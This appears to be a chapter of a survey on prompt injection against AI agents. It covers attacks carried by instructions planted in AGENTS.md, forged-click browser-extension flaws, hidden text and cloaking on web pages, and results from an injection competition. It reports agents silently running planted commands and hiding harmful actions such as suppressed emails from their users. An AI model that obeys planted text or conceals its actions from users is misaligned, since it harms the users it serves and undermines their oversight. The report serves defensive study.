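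Text can persist between an agent's sessions in an ordinary file, without a special memory system. Programming agents read standing instructions from settings files such as AGENTS.md at the start of a session. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 5 and had one session write an instruction into that file linking ordinary requests to a harmless test command. A later, independent session silently ran the command when it received an ordinary request. This single demonstration doesn't give a success rate or show how easily an outsider could get the instruction into the file.

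Bao and colleagues ran the experiment to trace such an action to its origin. Their tool gives each exchange with the model an identifier and attaches that identifier to any file the agent writes as a result. When another process opens the file, the tool records the link. It used 126 log entries to connect the two sessions. In separate speed tests, it slowed the agent by at most 8%. The tool can show investigators where an instruction came from, but it didn't prevent the command from running, and the researchers haven't yet measured how often it draws false links or misses real ones.

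### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

An attacker can also misuse an agent without giving it any text. Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's assistant read and act on web pages using the user's existing logins. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a flaw that let another extension start one of the assistant's tasks by forging a click.

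The flaw came from an incomplete fix for ClaudeBleed, a vulnerability that the security company LayerX had reported in late April. ClaudeBleed let other extensions send Claude their own instructions. CyberScoop reports that after Anthropic issued a partial fix on 6 May, LayerX could still take over the agent in some cases. As part of its response, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

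A click on the Claude website could start these tasks. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check, so any other extension with permission to run code on that site could fake the user's click. This is a classic software error, and Manifold says one added line would fix it. Because the flaw was in the extension, the attack worked with any Claude model.

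The error was serious because it let the extension use Claude's access to the user's mailbox, which an extension with permission to change only the Claude website can't normally open. This is another case of the confused deputy. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. It rated the flaw 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking". The Hacker News doesn't describe a way for the attacker to receive what Claude read, but opening the mailbox would also expose Claude to any message the attacker had sent there.

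Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and then closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked its internal report on that problem as resolved before 9 June. But Manifold found the vulnerable code unchanged in the 7 July version, eight releases after the one it had first tested. The Hacker News inspected the extension and confirmed this, and found no patch or public response from Anthropic as of 14 July.

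Anthropic also closed a second report from Manifold. A setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off all permission checks, but only the extension could create that address. Anthropic argued that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. Manifold worried that a future flaw might let an outsider use the setting too, and the forged click would then need no approval.

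In August Anthropic took the extension out of its trial phase. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with all safeguards on, no planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. On the older Opus 4.5, probes alone had lowered the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The announcement doesn't mention the forged click, and its tests measure a different kind of attack. One new safeguard compares each action with the user's original request, but if a forged click has supplied that request, reading the mailbox would match it.

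Other browsers have had similar problems. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how the company Forever Security used one extension to attack the assistants in five products, including Claude in Chrome, by taking over the web page from which each assistant accepted commands. The consequences depended on what the assistant could do. In Perplexity's Comet browser the attack could read any file on the computer, while in Edge it could control the agent but not read local files. These were demonstrations, and each required the user to have the attacker's extension installed already.

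### Compared with ordinary software dependencies

Ordinary software also depends on other people's work, and some of it is malicious. Developers who installed the tampered Cline release trusted a familiar name and got an extra program, much as the user in the WhatsApp demonstration approved one tool description and got another. An application can guard against both with an old remedy, storing a fingerprint of the approved version and asking for approval again if anything changes. This suits code and tool descriptions, which should rarely change, but not emails or memories, which are different every day.

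A fingerprint also doesn't show whether the approved version was safe. Anyone can read a tool description of a few sentences, which is easier than checking thousands of lines of code. But an analyst can test suspicious code by running it on an isolated machine and recording which files it opens, whereas the effect of a description depends on the model, the conversation and the other tools present. The poisoned daily-fact description could not have stolen any messages from an agent without WhatsApp, so a reviewer who tested it alone might have passed it. Some malicious code also runs only under certain conditions, but an analyst can at least search the code for them.

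An operating system can contain a malicious package by denying it the permissions it needs to do damage. A malicious sentence has no permissions of its own and works through those of the agent's other tools, so the user has to isolate the whole agent, for instance by using the daily-fact tool only in an agent that can't reach WhatsApp. Splitting the assistant with four sources and three sinks into two agents, one with two sources and one sink and the other with two of each, would cut the possible routes from twelve to six, but neither agent could then do a task that needs tools from both.

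Planted text is less reliable for an attacker than code, because a model may ignore it and a newer model may ignore it more often. But planted text can be harder to clean up. In another test, Bao and colleagues had an agent create an hourly job that kept running after the agent had exited. Attackers have long used such jobs, and an administrator can find them in the operating system's schedule. A false note about an accountant's address, by contrast, looks like every other note the assistant has saved, so a user who removes a malicious server also has to check what her agent stored while the server was connected.

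## What Google found when it searched the web for text aimed at AI agents

An attacker can target an agent through a web page it visits, without needing anyone to install a poisoned tool. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for web pages containing text aimed at AI systems that visit them. Google found many pranks and advertisements, a few attempts to steal or destroy data, and little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

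### How Google searched

Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that stores a new snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. The search had three stages:

1. A program looked for phrases common in prompt injections, such as those that tell a model to disregard its instructions or that address the reader as an AI.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
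3. People reviewed the results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote prompt injections in order to explain them. Nakibly and Babo had the same trouble when they searched GitHub for phrases. They compared a month of posts with a list of 3,721 phrases, then removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by a project's owner. Of the 123 posts left, 116 were false alarms, including 53 that were ordinary English and 29 security reports or discussions that quoted an attack.

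### What the texts were for

Most of the texts that Google confirmed fall into six groups. The first is pranks that do little harm, such as telling an AI to change its tone. In the second, site owners ask AIs to include context in summaries that they think readers need. Google considers this benign, though the same method could add a false claim or send readers to another site. A third group promotes a business over its competitors, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

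Other site owners want to keep AI agents away. Many tell them not to read the site, but one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources.

The last two groups are malicious. A small number of texts are meant to steal data, though the example Google shows was a site owner's experiment. Others contain commands that would delete the files on a user's computer if an assistant ran them, but Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work.

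Google doesn't publish a count for any group, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) provides counts. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for phrases and checked the matches by hand. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. Two other search services, which also cover servers that a web crawler can miss, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Nakibly and Babo cite a rate of 13 per million pages from this study, which seems to include those extra finds and is therefore a little too high.

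The table gives the purposes of all 15,387 texts. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Texts | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
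| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted only the model's hidden instructions. Most of the disruptive texts were requests for nonsense, such as strings of random numbers, but 157 contained commands meant to damage a database or a computer.

An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one of these texts about once every three and a half years. Ten million such agents would come across about 8,000 a day, most of them harmless. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can write a page to show up in the searches that a particular kind of victim is likely to make.

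Site owners wrote 81% of the texts in the Common Crawl sample, and more than half of those were in technical headers that browsers never display. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements. Only 220 texts, or 2%, were in comments and similar posts by visitors, but these were spread over 81 sites, so avoiding disreputable sites wouldn't fully protect an agent.

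Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the texts they had collected could influence models. They gave 100 of the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when a program had reduced the page to plain text. This removes the markup that shows which words are hidden from human visitors, so developers who simplify pages this way may make an agent easier to mislead. When the models received the full code of the page, the rate was 1.1%, but some small models couldn't process such long inputs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it. The models had no tools, so the experiment measured only changes to summaries, not harmful actions.

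### Whether attacks are increasing

Google repeated its search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious texts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no starting figure, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites. If it counted pages, a single site owner could produce a 32% rise by adding a line to every page. In the sample that Khodayari and colleagues studied, just two sites had repeated one kind of text across 1,463 pages.

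Injections of all kinds, taken together, seem to have been spreading more slowly a few months earlier. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages they had found in October 2025. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, and among those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% did. Malicious injections are a small part of the total, so they may still have grown faster than the rest.

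The latest figures come from GitHub, where Nakibly and Babo found that hidden text aimed at AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and proposed code changes between June and September 2026. But two-thirds of the texts in their study were notes that projects had left for their own agents, a use that grew fivefold in those months. Only 43 of the 2,281 texts were attacks, too few to judge with much confidence whether attacks were increasing.

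Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that until recently a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents are now more capable and so more valuable to hijack, and attackers can use their own agents to prepare attacks with little effort. The argument is reasonable, but a rise of unknown size over three months is only weak evidence for it.

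### What a search for phrases misses

Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has left social media for a separate study. The archive also doesn't contain private mailboxes, so the search could not have found emails like those used against Copilot and ChatGPT. A monthly snapshot would almost certainly have missed the deleted GitHub issue that may have started the attack on Cline, because the issue had its malicious title for only about five minutes.

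The search also relies on familiar wording, so Google acknowledges that it might miss unusual phrases. Khodayari and colleagues list further gaps in their own search, including instructions in other languages or inside images, so they treat their count as a minimum. Nakibly and Babo's search for hidden text didn't depend on wording, but it missed attacks in visible text.

A larger gap is text that misleads an agent without telling it to do anything. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a paper from Google DeepMind published in March 2026, describe six ways in which a web page or other content can work against an agent:

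- **Content injection** puts instructions where an agent reads them but a person doesn't, such as in a page's code. Much of what the web searches found belongs here.
- **Semantic manipulation** slants the material from which an agent draws its conclusions.
- **Cognitive state traps** plant false information in documents or memories that an agent will consult later, as in memory poisoning.
- **Behavioural control** uses explicit commands to make an agent act, for example by sending out private data.
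- **Systemic traps** target many agents at once. A fabricated financial report might lead thousands of trading agents to sell at the same moment.
- **Human-in-the-loop traps** use an agent to mislead its own user, perhaps with a reassuring summary of something she shouldn't approve.

The evidence for these traps is uneven. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap "has documented proof-of-concept attacks", but the paper itself describes the last two categories as more theoretical than some of the others.

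The success rates in the paper come from other researchers' experiments, which counted different things. In WASP, a test suite for web agents by Evtimov and colleagues (2025), simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's whole task much less often. Verma and Yadav (2025) put instructions into the code of 280 web pages and changed between 15% and 29% of the resulting summaries, depending on the model.

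Success rates in data theft experiments also varied widely. Shapira and colleagues (2025) succeeded more than 80% of the time against five agents by presenting malicious commands as helpful advice about the task. Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) averaged about 20% with simpler injections against a simulated banking assistant. These rates come from laboratory tests of models from 2025 or earlier, and they don't show how often injections on real web pages succeed.

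### False facts and slanted wording

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for dinner. One restaurant's website falsely claims that the restaurant next door has closed for repairs, so the agent books a table at the restaurant that made the claim. A search for prompt injections would miss this website because it contains no instructions or hidden text, and nothing on it would look odd to a person.

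Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which false information had this kind of effect. In one, Zou and colleagues (2025) added a few carefully written documents to a large collection that a model used for reference, which let them reliably change the model's answers to questions they had chosen.

Wording can change a model's output even when the facts stay the same. Shafiei and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematically equivalent problems phrased with "more", "less" or "equal", and the answers shifted in the direction of the word. Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the name of a text's supposed author, and the models' evaluations of the text changed. A seller who calls a product "the industry-standard solution" may therefore influence an agent's recommendation in much the same way as an attacker would.

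This is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising. People also believe false claims and respond to flattering descriptions, and laws against misleading advertising existed long before AI agents. But a person who reads the restaurant's website can be suspicious of it, while the user of an agent may see only the finished booking. An agent can guard against a false claim by checking it elsewhere, in this case on the other restaurant's website, but a slanted description contains no specific claim to check.

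### Pages that differ for agents and people

A site can also show an agent a different page from the one its user would see, which is called cloaking. Franklin and colleagues describe work by Zychlinski (2025) on a web server that tries to recognise visiting agents and gives them a page that looks the same but contains planted instructions. Common Crawl could miss such a page because its crawler might receive the harmless version.

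In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested how often sites treat agents differently. They sent two otherwise identical requests for pages from each of the 10,000 most popular sites at nearly the same moment, one under the name of an ordinary browser and one under the name that ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for a user. Many pages change between visits anyway, for example because their adverts rotate, so the researchers also made repeated visits as a browser to measure the normal variation. Without this correction, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

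The supposed agent received the same page on 74% of sites and an altered page on 5%. The other 21% refused to serve it. Text written only for agents was rare, and some alterations have harmless causes, such as sites simplifying pages for programs that don't run scripts. So cloaking seems uncommon on popular sites. However, Chen and colleagues mention reports from 2026 of sponsored text and a defamatory biography that sites served only to AI visitors.

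The refusals affected users more. On most of the pages involved, being refused changed what an agent told its user. A site can therefore influence an agent's answer by withholding information, even if the owner only wants to keep crawlers out. Most of the refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser, so an agent that identifies itself honestly is refused more often.

Sites probably refuse real agents less often than this. Anthropic's page fetcher, which sites can recognise by its network address, received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to send to an imitation of it. Most of the study's tests would also have missed a malicious site that responded only to requests from an AI company's real addresses.

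### A harmful website with no hidden instruction

Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in August 2026, described earlier, shows that a website can also harm an agent through the files it supplies. Willison (2026) at first discussed it as a prompt injection in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Three days later he accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and he suggested calling the attack a "confused environment attack".

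In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the malicious program. Auto mode's check, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command to stop it. Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default.

Programs that load the wrong file are an old problem, but here the agent itself chose to fetch the files and run code near them. An ordinary program does this only if its programmer has told it to. Willison agrees with Rehberger that developers should run unattended agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. This limits the damage a misled agent can do, whether the cause was an instruction, a false fact or a file. Rehberger's attack was a test with no outside victims.

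### Criminal interest and confirmed harm

Evidence of criminal interest in these techniques grew during 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. These reports suggest a more serious purpose than most of the pranks and experiments Google found. But the hidden text doesn't prove that any agent made a payment, and the tools being developed may never work.

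An established group of attackers has also used text aimed at AI. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script with an injection meant to interfere with AI tools that examine code. As the title indicates, the text concerned nuclear weapons, presumably so that a cautious model would refuse to continue the analysis. Defenders' AI tools could be vulnerable to this in practice, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to about half of the GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed.

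Counts from security companies need particular care because these companies sell protection against the attacks they report and often see only their own customers' traffic. A number of malicious pages means little without the number of pages searched and a clear definition of an attack. Nakibly and Babo also work for a security company, Radware, but they give both and have published every text they found. Their rate is much less alarming than a bare count of malicious posts would be. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Google nor the security company Palo Alto Networks, which has also reported real injections on websites, estimates how common such injections are.

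A search of web pages can count attempts, but it can't show what an agent did after reading one. Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues report a case in which a page they found led to a user losing money or data. Such cases may exist but go unreported, because the user of a misled agent may see only an ordinary answer, and the owner of a malicious site has no reason to report a success. The companies that run the agents are better placed to find these cases, because their logs can show both the page an agent read and what it did next.

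## What 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models showed

A public competition in late 2025, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, measured how often determined people could turn an agent against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 succeeded.

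Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, helped design the scenarios. The AI centre at NIST, the US standards agency, worked on the resulting paper. NIST values such competitions because participants develop new attacks, whereas a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date.

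Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its models were the hardest to attack. Participants saw the models under random names, so a company's reputation couldn't influence which ones they chose. The scenarios may still have suited some developers' training better than others'.

### What the attackers controlled and knew

Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation. A user had given the agent an ordinary task, the agent had called some tools, and the attacker could fill one marked gap in a tool's output, a file or a web page. In 18 scenarios the agent had tools for areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance. In 15 it worked on a software project, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The main results cover 37 scenarios, leaving out four from a trial round.

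In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the mailbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which would cause the user to miss the deadline. In every scenario, the harmful action was related to the agent's task, so an agent couldn't protect itself just by refusing unrelated actions. An assistant that sorts mail, for example, has good reason to mark some messages as read.

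The attackers had more information than most real ones would. They could read the conversation so far, which showed some of the agent's tools in use, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They could start again as often as they liked, but they couldn't send a second message in the same conversation after seeing the agent's response.

Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output. It turned off "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, in every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results therefore apply to models without much of the protection that a finished product has.

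### The requirement to hide the attack

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action. A language model then scored the answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. Seven other scenarios used only the check on the action, and two used only the language model's scores.

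Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because most users read only an agent's final answer. Users could read the log of everything the agent did, but these logs are long and hard to follow, and someone who sees a tidy summary of the day's mail has no particular reason to open one.

This requirement makes the reported success rates much lower than the rates of harmful actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5%, but only 23.7% of the attacks that produced the harmful action also passed the check on the answer, so it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts ($0.005 / 0.237 \approx 0.021$). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 8.5% and took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

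The relevant figure depends on the attack. An attacker who wants a user to miss a deadline needs the user not to notice, but one who wants a password can use it as soon as the agent has sent it, even if the agent then tells the user what it did.

The success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

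### Success rates by model and task

Every model failed against some attacks. Attackers succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000. Their success rate was 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It was also low against OpenAI's models, and generally higher against models whose weights anyone can download.

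Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They also broke DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 scenarios it was tested on. DeepSeek V3.1 and two other models can't process images, so they were tested only on the scenarios without screenshots.

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer and 2.51% on programming agents. The large number of attempts keeps the margin of error on each average below 0.2 percentage points, but the computer-use figure comes from only eight scenarios, and a different eight might have given a quite different result.

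The order also varied between models. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a computer (1.1%) than when using tools (0.6%), as was Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that programming agents did better because their scenarios used records of real programming sessions, which may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, an agent might do worse in an unfamiliar setting than it does on programming tasks.

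Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and success rates showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. Skill was less evenly spread, and a small group of participants produced a large share of the results. An average over all 464 people therefore understates what the best of them could do.

### What repeated attempts add up to

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

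$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it would be 59% after ten attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. With the same 0.5% chance of success on every attempt, about 20% of the scenarios, or seven, would have remained unbroken ($0.995^{324} \approx 0.20$), but 24 actually did. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but the successes were probably concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak.

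Suppose that an attacker faces one of the 37 scenarios at random and can't switch to another. In 13 of them each attempt has a 1.42% chance, and in the other 24 it has none, so the average is still 0.5%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then

$$\tfrac{13}{37}\left[1 - (1 - 0.0142)^{100}\right] \approx 0.27$$

Even with unlimited attempts it can't exceed 35%. More generally, if $p$ varies from one situation to another, the simple formula applied to the average rate gives too high an answer:

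$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1 - p)^n\right] \le 1 - (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations. The earlier figures for Opus 4.5 in programming tasks fell short of the simple formula in the same way.

Participants could learn from each response, change their text and try again. When Dziemian and colleagues later repeated attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked against the same model at least half the time. An attacker who finds such a text by testing on their own copy of an agent therefore has a much better chance than 0.5% against the next victim.

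| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| The average is 0.5%, but only 13 of 37 situations are vulnerable | 0.5% | 5% | 27% | 35% |
| The attacker repeats a tested text that works half the time | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. For a few models, successes also rose sharply at some points, probably because someone had found an effective method and reused it.

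### Why the rates are an upper bound only in one sense

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The Arena gave attackers details that a real attacker would often have to find out first, and many attacks would fail without them. For example, a stranger who emails a mail assistant normally can't read its conversation with the user, and may not know which tools it has or how it identifies each message. The bound doesn't cover attacks over several exchanges, in which an attacker could adapt to what the agent does.

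Some real attackers do have this knowledge. For example, anyone could read the prompt and list of tools in Cline's public triage workflow. For an agent in an open software project, the Arena's assumptions don't especially favor the attacker.

The success rates also average in attempts by beginners, early experiments and attempts that participants thought too poor to submit. A skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average, and one with no need to hide would succeed even more often. The filters that Gray Swan switched off would have stopped some attacks, but there is no way to estimate how many from the competition.

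The chance that an agent will be hijacked on a given day depends on how often it meets an attack as well as on these success rates, and planted text on the web is rare. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may still process thousands of outside inputs a day. If one in every 10,000 inputs were a well-informed attack and 0.5% of those attacks succeeded, an agent would be hijacked on average once every two million inputs.

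### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent uses, or may find it cheaper to practise on another. To see how well attacks on one model worked on others, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two others.

| Model the attack first beat | Success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate on other models |
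|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Only 44 attacks in the collection had beaten Opus 4.5, and these worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on other vulnerable models but almost never on the strongest ones. Someone who practised only on a free model like Qwen3 VL would therefore have learned little about how to beat Opus 4.5.

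Selection may partly explain this. The few texts that beat the hardest target were probably written by skilled people, and good attacks should also work well against easier targets. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these texts exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. The transfer results are consistent with that, but they don't show what happened inside the models.

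Some attacks also worked across tasks with almost no changes. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to convert each successful text into 768 numbers, then linked texts whose numbers were very similar. This produced five groups of nearly identical texts, four of which came from one participant each. The largest group contained 63 texts, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This resembles a single flaw in a shared software component, except that patching a component can't remove it. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to build protection into the system around the model as well as improve training.

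Real attackers rarely need to break all 13 models. But if a company switches models after an attack, the same text may still work, particularly if the old model was the stronger one.

### Whether more capable models are safer

Dziemian and colleagues found only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to attack. Such models might be safer because they understand more clearly whose instructions to follow. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, did tend to be somewhat harder to attack, with a correlation of $r = -0.31$ between score and attackers' success rate. But with $p = 0.3$, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated.

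With only 13 models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate relation, because a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold. A science score is also only one measure of capability, and it may not reflect how well a model can tell a user's request from a stranger's.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. These rates aren't fully comparable because Kimi K2 wasn't tested in the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst. Gemini's rate of 8.9% with tools suggests a gap would remain in a fairer comparison.

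Among Anthropic's models, robustness rose with capability, from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. Models from one developer probably share much of their safety training, so comparing them reduces one source of variation. But three Claude models are a small sample, and only Haiku ran with thinking on.

It is unclear whether thinking makes models harder to attack. Of the collected attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also used thinking and was the easiest model to attack. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability, which fits the evidence better than the idea that more capable models are automatically safer.

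Capability also affects how much damage a successful attack does. A weak agent may fail at a complicated task for an attacker, just as it does for its user. A stronger agent might be hijacked less often but do more damage when it is.

### Newer models and later rounds

All 13 models are now out of date. Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI announced its own that month in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Results for the models just before these suggest that developers have made progress, though there is no common scale for measuring how much.

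Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Both findings compare Anthropic's models only with one another, not with OpenAI's or Google's.

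A model that resists planted commands may still be incautious in other ways. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The finding concerns the model's general behaviour, not just injection, but an attacker who falsely claims the user's permission relies on the same tendency.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. That is about one failure in 35 for text from outside sources and one in 10,000 for direct attacks. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that outside text is still the harder problem. The indirect failure rate of 2.87% can't be compared with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the Arena, because the attacks were different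 and competitors' failed experiments lower the Arena average, which doesn't happen with a fixed set of attacks.

Developers also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models current in mid-2026. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 against injection in four settings and reported how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts, up to 100 or 200 depending on the test. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, for attacks through connected services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

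When Dziemian and colleagues repeated the attacks collected in the Arena, they added a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. On that model, 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the attacks were in the collection because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, which explains some of the gap. Nobody had yet adapted an attack to Gemini 3 Pro.

Later rounds should give better comparisons, because people can attack the new models directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on complete agents as companies sell them, which can test the filters and other protections that the first Arena left out. A developer's rank could change, since a fairly weak model in a well-protected product may be harder to exploit than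 a strong model without protection.

### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve those models. Developers could, for example, train a model to resist every attack that worked. A study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang University in China and KTH in Sweden suggests that the number of attacks can be a poor guide to how useful they are for this training.

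In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes how researchers used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on.

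The copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) against the most effective of these attacks, while the other copy failed in at most 11 (27.5%). Training on the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be partly chance, though its repetition in other setups makes that less likely. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model. Since the comparison is between two trained copies, it shows that training on more attacks can leave an agent easier to hijack than training on fewer, but not that training made either copy worse than the original.

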